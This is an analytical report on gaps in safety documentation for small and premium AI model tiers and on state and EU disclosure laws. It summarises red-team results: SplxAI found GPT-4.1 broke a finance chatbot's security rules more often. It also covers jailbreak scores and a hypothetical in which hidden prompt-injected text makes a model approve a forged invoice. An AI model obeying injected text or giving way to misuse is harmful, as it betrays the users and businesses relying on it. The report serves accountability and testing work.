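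An addendum can be much narrower than a full card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covered sensitive conversations after an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that undesirable responses fell by 65–80%. This is useful evidence about how the model responds to people in distress, but it can't replace new jailbreak or factual tests.

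Google updated the same model card when Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from preview to general release, and kept the two sets of results side by side, which makes the later decline in safety results easy to see. Subtracting one set from the other suggests that violations rose by a further 4.6 percentage points on written prompts and 3.3 on prompts with images between April and June 2025. This assumes that Google used the same tests and the same version of 2.0 Flash as the baseline both times.

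Anthropic keeps dated changelogs of corrections to its system cards and includes dates in its API model names, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 for Haiku 4.5. The date helps customers stay on one version, and the changelog helps them check whether Anthropic has revised what it published about that version. But a correction doesn't mean the model was retested, and an unchanged card can't show how well the same version resists jailbreaks invented later.

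For a developer who stays on one snapshot, the practices compare as follows:

| Practice | What the developer can learn | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's separate update documents | Scores for the new version, usually beside an older model | How the new version differs from the developer's own snapshot, if OpenAI leaves that out of the tables |
| OpenAI's change logs | When OpenAI corrected a result or added a model | Whether an unchanged result would hold on newer tests |
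| Google's revised card for 2.5 Flash | How the preview and the release each compared with 2.0 Flash | The violation rate of any of the three |
| Anthropic's dated names and changelogs | Which version they have and how the card has changed | How that version would do against newer attacks |

OpenAI's August tables on refusing dangerous biology and hacking requests list July's Sol beside August's Sol, so a customer can see how the update changed the larger model. Neither table includes July's Luna. OpenAI could close the largest gap in Luna's documentation by adding a column for that version to each table.

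## Small tiers released with late, thin or missing safety documents

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano without a system card, and published some safety scores a month later. In March 2026 it covered GPT-5.4 mini in a system card appendix on launch day, but the card doesn't cover GPT-5.4 nano, which was released at the same time. Developers' voluntary promises from 2023 and 2024 rarely apply to small models, because they mostly concern models at or beyond the frontier. The most expensive variants can also go without tests of their own, as critics of GPT-5.4 Pro pointed out.

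### GPT-4.1, mini and nano

OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, although it had published them for earlier fine-tuned models (existing models given further training).

These were significant releases. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* reported that GPT-4.1 mini matched or beat GPT-4o on tests of intelligence while costing 83% less, and that the new models outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". The table shows some of the results behind that last claim, as percentages. A dash means OpenAI gave no score.

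| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 66.3 | 65.0 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 40.2 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 48.1 | 49.6 | 29.4 | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6 | 23.6 | – | 33.2 | 8.7 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 87.4 | 84.1 | 74.5 | 81.0 | 78.4 |
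| Writing within set constraints (COLLIE) | 65.8 | 54.6 | 42.5 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

Nano answered science questions better than GPT-4o but followed instructions less reliably than GPT-4o mini, the older small model. This matters for safety because companies usually write a chatbot's rules as instructions to the model. A customer who switched from GPT-4o mini to nano for the lower price could have ended up with a cleverer chatbot that broke more of those rules.

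SplxAI, a company that tests AI products by attacking them, tested the full GPT-4.1 for this kind of problem. It set up a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security rules, covering risks such as data leaks and harmful content, and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. SplxAI found that, given the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

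OpenAI had advised customers to be explicit, because early testers found that GPT-4.1 took instructions more literally. SplxAI added OpenAI's advice to its existing instructions, but this didn't solve the problem and sometimes raised the error rate. The team got better results with new instructions, which took four to five hours to write from scratch.

SplxAI sells this kind of testing. GPT-4o also had an advantage in the comparison, because SplxAI had first used the original instructions with that model. The comparison is still realistic, since many customers would switch models and keep their old instructions. CyberScoop reported no SplxAI results for mini or nano.

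### The scores that came later

On May 14, 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to ChatGPT. Mini became the fallback for free users who had used up their GPT-4o allowance. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that both models had gone through "standard safety evaluations" and that the results were in its new Safety Evaluations Hub. ChatGPT users could therefore see some safety results from the first day, while API customers had waited a month. The note does not mention GPT-4.1 nano.

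The hub is a web page of scores for several models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quoted OpenAI as saying that the hub shows a subset of the company's safety results and would be updated periodically. The page makes it easy to compare models, but a system card also explains the tests and the reasons for releasing the model.

eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) listed five scores for the full GPT-4.1:

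| Test | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, safe answers | 0.99 |
| Jailbreaks written by people, safe answers | 0.96 |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.23 |
| SimpleQA, right answers | 0.40 |
| PersonQA, right answers | 0.63 |

Of the five scores, a customer in April would most have wanted the StrongReject score. OpenAI has calculated it in different ways, so 0.23 is hard to convert into a failure rate, but eWeek noted that GPT-4.1 resisted these jailbreak attacks less well than o3 or even GPT-4o mini. None of the five scores measures dangerous capabilities or alignment.

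OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT in February 2026 but did not change the API at that time. Companies could therefore still build products on both models ten months after OpenAI launched them without a system card.

OpenAI first documented the nano line in detail in August 2025, in *GPT-5*, which lists gpt-5-thinking-nano as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano. But when OpenAI wrote that its filters for biological and chemical risk covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, it did not include nano in that statement.

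### What the developers had promised

OpenAI could release GPT-4.1 without a system card and not clearly break a promise, because the promises were narrower than many people assumed. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe three promises Google had made and describe other leading AI companies as signatories too.

At a White House meeting in July 2023, the companies promised to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover safety tests (including tests of dangerous capabilities, where publishing them was responsible), important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

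The G7 code of conduct followed in October 2023. It asks companies to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of "advanced AI systems" and on what people should and shouldn't use them for.

Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of safety evaluations. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good, but should share the details with their home government. They also promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics play in assessing risks.

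| Commitment | Models it covers | Does it cover a typical small tier? |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Major public releases more powerful than the state of the art | No |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "Advanced AI systems" | Possibly |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI | Probably not |

The White House wording covers a model only if it is a major public release and more powerful than existing models. Small tiers usually fail the second condition. GPT-5.6 Luna was a major public release, since it became ChatGPT's free default, but it was less powerful than Sol. Haiku and Flash-Lite are likewise excluded whenever a stronger model is on sale, however many people use them.

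A small tier that comes out before its flagship is a harder case. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini scored higher than the larger o1 on graduate-level science questions (77.2% to 75.7%) and competition maths (87.3% to 74.3%), but lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (86.9% to 91.8%). Whether that made o3-mini more powerful than the state of the art depends on which test counts most. OpenAI published a full system card for it regardless.

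GPT-4.1 had the best score on SWE-bench Verified of the eight OpenAI models in the launch table, but o1 and o3-mini were well ahead on science and maths. OpenAI compared it only with its own models, so the launch tables did not show how it stood against the rest of the industry. Each company judges for itself whether the White House promise covers a release, which is a weakness even for flagships. Laws have since added duties with their own definitions.

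### Should weaker models be exempt?

OpenAI defended its decision on GPT-4.1 by pointing CyberScoop to two policies. The first, its framework for dangerous capabilities, focuses on severe harm. It applies to new or updated models that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless the company's existing safeguards report already covers the risk. In the second, a 2023 post on AI governance, OpenAI said it would prioritise testing models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

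This makes sense because laboratory studies with human participants take a lot of time, and there is little point in repeating them for a model that knows less than one already on sale. The weaker model adds little danger if an attacker can already use the stronger one.

But that last step fails if the weaker model is easier to trick, as GPT-6 Luna later was. And newer models are not always harder to trick, as GPT-4.1's low StrongReject score shows.

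Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, accepted that OpenAI's distinction between frontier and fine-tuned models was consistent. But he objected that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, which he described as its most popular model among businesses. He expected many businesses to upgrade and thought OpenAI should have taken that into account. This is a strong argument for reporting ordinary safety scores, because even a low failure rate affects many people when a model is popular.

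People may also use a small tier without choosing it. In late 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5-Codex-Mini, and its programming product began suggesting that users switch to this model when they reached 90% of a five-hour limit. The release note gives the amount of extra usage they would get but no safety results.

There is also good evidence that a model's behaviour can get worse without any gain in ability. In June 2025 OpenAI released a new snapshot of o4-mini that was meant only to improve the length of its answers. The company withdrew it less than a week later because automatic monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. OpenAI didn't say how large the increase was or what kind of content was flagged. A rule that calls for safety documents only when a model becomes more capable would not have covered this change.

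Low prices create a further risk. At launch prices, a fraudster generating a million scam messages, each with 300 tokens of input and 300 of output, would have paid $3,000 to use GPT-4.1 and $150 to use GPT-4.1 nano. Writing a scam message takes no frontier ability, so a capability threshold is the wrong way to judge this risk. The useful evidence would be how often nano refuses such requests and how well OpenAI detects accounts that send them in bulk.

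Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that people could reasonably disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, and that dropping a commitment was better than leaving it in place and not following it. He wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from its earlier commitment.

Separating the question of testing from the question of publishing resolves much of this disagreement. By May 2025 OpenAI had run its standard tests on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so publishing a table of the results would have taken very little work. An exemption is much easier to justify for expensive tests of dangerous capabilities than for scores the company already has.

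### Late documents from Google

Google's delays in early 2025 affected its flagship as well as Flash. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, and on April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that a model card was "forthcoming". Google had still not released one when Nolan and Kahn published their article on April 9. They judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly fell within the White House commitment.

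The spokesperson also said that Google had completed its tests, including assurance evaluations, before the release. If so, the company already had the main results and was slow to publish them. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, found such delays particularly disappointing because the companies had volunteered to write the reports. OpenAI also published its card for Deep Research, a research agent, weeks after launch. Critics complained that Meta's safety report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail.

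The model card for the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash is dated April 2025, the same month as Google's first safety results for its successor, 2.5 Flash. Early customers therefore seem to have chosen 2.0 Flash without a model card, and Google was already replacing the model by the time they could read one.

By contrast, Google published results for 2.5 Flash during the preview, about two months before general release. Customers could therefore consider the safety declines before moving an important product to the new model.

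### GPT-5.4 mini and nano

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano on March 17, 2026. Mini went to Free and Go users of ChatGPT through a Thinking option, and became the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on the larger model. Nano was available only through the API, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* refers readers to a system card addendum for "the models' safeguards". The addendum is an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which came out 12 days before the announcement. The addendum covers only mini, and the card does not mention nano.

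The table compares what OpenAI reports in the card for the larger model and for mini.

| Subject | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests for harmful content | Yes | Yes |
| Long simulated conversations on mental health and self-harm | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast of violations in ordinary use | Yes | No |
| Jailbreaks | Yes | No |
| Prompt injection | Yes | No |
| Harmful requests with images | Yes | No |
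| Health questions | Yes | No |
| Avoiding damage to a user's files | Yes | No |
| Asking for confirmation while using a computer | Yes | No |
| Control over written reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| How well a monitor can read the reasoning | Yes | No |
| Biology tests | Four | Four |
| OpenAI's own hacking tests | Three | Two |
| AI self-improvement tests | Three | Two |
| Outside evaluators | Two | None |

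The missing tests matter because OpenAI promoted mini for controlling computers and for acting as a subagent, a helper that takes on part of a larger model's task. Mini completed 72.1% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.4. Because mini can do almost as much on a computer, it can encounter many of the same hostile web pages and delete the same files, but customers had no published score for how it handles either risk.

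### How OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 mini

OpenAI rated mini below High for biology, hacking and AI self-improvement, although it treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in the first two. It explained the biology rating in unusual detail, starting with GPT-5, which it had treated as High as a precaution. In the mini appendix, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached that level.

The main reason was a randomised controlled trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was whether participants completed a set of steps modelled on reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic code. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. In a pooled estimate, participants with AI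 succeeded at 1.42 times the rate of the others, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is better evidence than a quiz because it measures what people managed to do. But the interval runs from a moderate disadvantage to more than two and a half times the success rate, so the trial can't rule out meaningful help. GPT-5 also became available only partway through. OpenAI acknowledged this and said participants may have been less motivated than a real attacker, but it did not think these limits changed its conclusion.

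OpenAI then argued that mini has about as much biology knowledge as GPT-5. The scores are percentages, and in the last column mini's refusals and partial answers are counted as correct.

| Biology test | Experts' benchmark | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 22.1 | 41.91 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
| Published laboratory methods | 54 | 36.73 | 33.64 | 34.24 |
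| Practical know-how | 80 | 74.33 | 71.67 | 77.77 |
| Unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4 | 32.75 | 31.91 | 33.11 |

Mini scores below GPT-5 on three of the four tests before the adjustment, but above GPT-5 on three after it. OpenAI called the adjustment very conservative and gave more weight to the laboratory trial. Its conclusion is reasonable, since mini stays below the experts on three tests with or without the adjustment, but nobody in the trial used mini. Mini's rating depends on a comparison with a larger, older model and on a disputed reading of a trial that tested several models together.

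OpenAI gives much less explanation for the hacking rating. Mini scored 81.32% on OpenAI's hacking puzzles and 83.33% on flaws in web applications, close to GPT-5.4's 88.23% and 86.27%. To count as High, a model must also do very well in simulated attacks on networks, but OpenAI did not include a result for mini on that test, which could have settled whether it qualified.

On one self-improvement test, mini scored 7.5% and the larger model 4.16%. The test has only 20 problems, so the gap is less than one problem and means very little. On a larger-scale test of changes to OpenAI's own code, mini scored lower than the larger model, with 54.00% against 59.33%.

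These ratings affect how a model is protected as well as how it is documented. OpenAI wrote that mini had received its full safety training, including for biology, but the appendix did not describe any filters outside the model. That leaves customers unsure whether mini had the filters that covered gpt-5-thinking-mini, the model it was replacing in ChatGPT.

### Nano's missing results

OpenAI recommended nano for classification, data extraction, ranking and simpler coding subtasks. Nano's users are mostly companies, and many people may never know that it has processed their documents. In a safety failure, nano might approve a forged invoice because of hidden text in it, so prompt-injection results would be particularly useful.

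Nano is weaker than mini on every capability test in the launch tables. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for skipping safety tests. It would have been a fair reason to skip some tests of dangerous capabilities, but not the tests for prompt injection or harmful content.

By OpenAI's earlier standards, nano was capable enough to deserve attention. It beat GPT-5 mini on all five coding and tool-use tests in the launch tables, though nano was run at a higher reasoning setting. OpenAI had published safety results for GPT-5 mini seven months before nano's launch, and it published them for GPT-5.6 Luna less than four months after.

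### GPT-5.4 Pro

Expensive models also have gaps in their safety documents. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) criticised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5 with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They thought Pro was probably the best model in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research and organising cyberattacks.

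They found the problem by accident. While testing another model, they spent $6,000 running biology tasks on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did much better than they expected, and they found no published safety results to compare theirs with. They estimated that, for at least two months, GPT-5.2 Pro had been the leading model on some biology tasks with both good and harmful uses.

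A commenter replied that Pro models appear to be the ordinary Thinking models with an added system that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. The critics accepted this and corrected their post. OpenAI had said something similar about o3-pro in June 2025, referring users to the o3 card because both used the same underlying model. On this view, tests of the ordinary model already cover Pro, since a determined user could ask the ordinary model the same question many times.

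That reply answers much of the criticism but not all of it. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, eight independent attempts have about an 83% chance of including at least one correct answer. An expert could pick out the correct answer from eight, but a novice might not know which one to trust. A system that chooses well among the attempts could therefore give a novice far more help than the ordinary model does. Real attempts are not fully independent and the selection is imperfect, so the true gain would be smaller.

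OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking-pro separately on biology because the ordinary GPT-5 model was near the High threshold. Critics argued that outsiders could not tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro also needed separate testing. But they thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, partly because OpenAI's filters apply to it.

Miles Brundage, whose comment on o3-pro appears in the discussion below the post, argued that the term "system card" implies that more than the model matters, and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be similar, it should say so. OpenAI did roughly this in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.5* described GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with more parallel computing. OpenAI said it generally treated GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for Pro's and tested Pro separately where the extra computing could change the risk.

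Such an exemption is harder to justify for Nano than for Pro, because Nano is a separate model. Mahajan and a co-author proposed that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation run quick, independent checks after each major release, and named cost as the main obstacle. At $1.25 per million output tokens, Nano would be much cheaper for outsiders to test than Pro, so cost would be a small obstacle.

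## What laws and official codes require for small tiers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require safety reports only for AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A small tier can fall below that threshold even if it was distilled from a flagship well above it, and the developer then doesn't have to produce a safety report for it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more small tiers, but the full report goes to officials and the developer may not have to publish a summary. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the state laws may miss larger models too.

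### The three state laws

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, and it becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

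New York and Illinois copied these definitions. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table is based on the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) and, for Illinois's SB 315, on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

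| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| Rule on distilled models | None | None, though the 2025 version had one | None |
| Safety report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
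| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the date the Illinois law takes effect. The duty to publish a safety framework begins a year later, but the clause on release reports has no separate date, so it seems to apply from the start.

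Under all three laws, a model's total includes the operations used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change to an earlier model. A small model's total can therefore depend on how the developer made it. If the developer trimmed its flagship and retrained what was left, the flagship's operations arguably count. On the most natural reading, they don't count if the developer trained a new, smaller network on the flagship's answers, because the flagship's training was a separate run.

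In the release report, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its own framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

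Catastrophic risk here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore comply without publishing any scores, even for its flagship, on hate speech, factual errors or teenagers' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

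A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model needs a new report, but the developer decides when a change is large enough, using criteria described in its own framework. If GPT-5.6 Luna were a frontier model, OpenAI would have used its own criteria to decide whether the August update needed a new report.

A large developer that fails to publish a required report risks a penalty of up to $1 million in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies only to frontier models, so these laws would not punish a false claim about a small tier below the threshold.

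SB 53's whistleblower protections extend to smaller models because they cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. A safety employee at such a company could therefore report a serious danger from a small tier and be protected. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

### The EU's Act and Code

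The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and one factor it considers is the number of users, so popularity matters legally in a way that it doesn't in the three states.

Developers can meet the Act's duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), founder of the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, wrote that the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta.

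The Code's chapter on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The developer must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time the model goes on sale. The Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer supplies an interim report first.

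A Model Report contains much more than a state release report. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must provide all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the versions on sale and how their risks and protections differ. If a deliberate change to a model undermines the original safety case, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

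The public gets much less: developers publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove commercially sensitive details. If a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model they have already assessed, they don't have to publish a summary or update the Model Report every six months. According to Kris Yotam's wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that status can also remove the need for outside evaluators, and developers judge similarity partly by comparing benchmark scores.

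Campos used Anthropic's tiers to explain the clause. If the company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two.

The condition about similar protections matters because GPT-6 Luna is much easier to jailbreak than Astra, so a lower capability score alone would not show that Luna is as safe. A developer that relies on the clause has to justify doing so to the AI Office in the Model Report, but outsiders may never see the argument.

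### One small model under each regime

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a flagship with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It now trains a new small model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, of which the flagship wrote 5 trillion. The flagship has 500 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes two:

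training the small model = 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴

writing text with the flagship = 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10²⁴

The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about a ninth of the state threshold, so the small model is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, whether or not the flagship's writing is counted.

The small model's own training compute is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but recital 111 includes the generation of synthetic data in training compute, which takes the total just over the threshold. The company could still contest the resulting presumption of systemic risk.

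The table shows which documents the company would have to produce for each model, assuming it has signed the EU Code. A firm that only builds a chatbot on the small model would not have to produce any of them.

| Regime | For the flagship | For the small model |
|---|---|---|
| California | Public framework and release report | Nothing |
| New York, from 2027 | Public framework and release report | Nothing |
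| Illinois, from 2027 | Public release report; framework and audit summary from 2028 | Nothing |
| EU, if the small model counts as below 10²⁵ | Model Report to the AI Office; public safety summary where necessary; public training-data summary | Public training-data summary |
| EU, if it counts as above 10²⁵ | The same | Model Report to the AI Office; public training-data summary; public safety summary where necessary, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" |

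New York's original law might have treated small models differently. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2025 version also covered models made from a frontier model through knowledge distillation, but the amendment removed this rule. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) adds that the rule applied only if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

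Training the small model would cost about $8.3 million, assuming a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the model would have met the cost test. The company might still have argued that it was exempt because its cheap tier was clearly weaker, since the old law counted distillation only where the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities". Even so, the rule addressed the right problem, because a small model can keep much of its teacher's knowledge but lose its resistance to misuse.

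### The training-data summary for Luna

The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to summarize their training data, whether or not a model poses systemic risk. The summary covers the sources of the data, not the results of safety tests.

OpenAI documented a small tier, Luna, better than its flagship. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) found a summary for Luna through one of OpenAI's help pages, but no equivalent for Sol or Terra. OpenAI had last updated Luna's summary on July 23, two weeks after the model's release. The lab gave the summary 67.76% for transparency, a C+, and 47.52% for usefulness, a D+. The summary lost points mainly for general statements where the official template encourages detail. Its section on public data sources scored 7.69% for usefulness.

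The lab's evaluation dates from August 4, and OpenAI may have published the missing summaries since then. The lab didn't explain the gap. Model size is not a good explanation, because the duty applies regardless of size. OpenAI may have been publishing the summaries one at a time, or it may regard Sol and Terra as modified versions of earlier models and Luna as new. The lab also classified Luna as new. If one document was meant to cover all three models, OpenAI could clarify this by naming Sol and Terra in it.

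### Kaplan's statement and the compute threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on social media and said that people often overestimate the computing behind Claude.

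backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The state laws also count reinforcement learning, so on a plain reading most of the year's Claude models were not frontier models and needed no release report.

机器之心 describes the figure as the computing for a single training run, but the laws add later training to the total for the earlier model, so the legal total may be higher. If Anthropic trained a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 5 × 10²⁵ to turn it into a new version, each run would be below the threshold but the new version's total would be above it.

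Anthropic did not say which models were below 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that several Opus 4 models were, and that the more powerful Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 were not. If some Opus models fell below the threshold, Claude Haiku 5.5 very likely did too. In that case, Anthropic published Haiku 5.5's detailed system card voluntarily, and state law would not stop the company from dropping the card for the next Haiku.

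Outsiders usually can't check whether a particular small tier is covered, because developers rarely publish their training compute. For example, SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 nano without safety results in March 2026, but whether OpenAI owed a report depends on the model's training compute, which is not public.

A fixed compute threshold also covers less as training methods improve. Nesov estimated that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. On that estimate, training a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now take about 10²⁶, and another improvement of the same size would cut that to about 3.3 × 10²⁵. The developer would no longer have to report on the model, even though it would be just as capable of causing harm.

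Growing budgets, however, tend to bring more models over the compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Those forecasts may be too high if they rest on the kind of outside estimates that McCandlish disputed. Even if they are right, the models that cross the threshold will mostly be flagships.

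The EU has faced pressure to cover fewer models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to focus on the most advanced models. Campos said in 2025 that they had suggested 10²⁶, which he thought would cover Claude 3 and anything larger. Kaplan's figures suggest that this threshold would have missed even most of the Claude models released in 2026, two years after Claude 3.

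Compute still has an advantage as a legal test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a model's abilities can be measured only afterwards. Kaplan's article discusses an alternative, pretraining loss, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using it to set shared limits on AI development. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so it would be a poor guide to a small tier that gains many of its skills at that stage.

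Lowering the state threshold to 10²⁵ would cover more small tiers, but it would also cover models from smaller companies, which California's legislature wanted to spare. A more precise change would require a release report for every general-purpose model from a large frontier developer, whatever its training compute. These companies have over $500 million in revenue and already run many of the tests, so they can afford the reports. The law could still let them skip the most expensive tests for weaker models if they explained why.

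California's SB 53 gives the state's Department of Technology until January 1, 2027 to recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model, and directs it to favour definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify. The legislature would have to pass any change. New York's new AI office will be able to add publication requirements by regulation, but the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models, so the office probably could not extend them to a small tier below 10²⁶.
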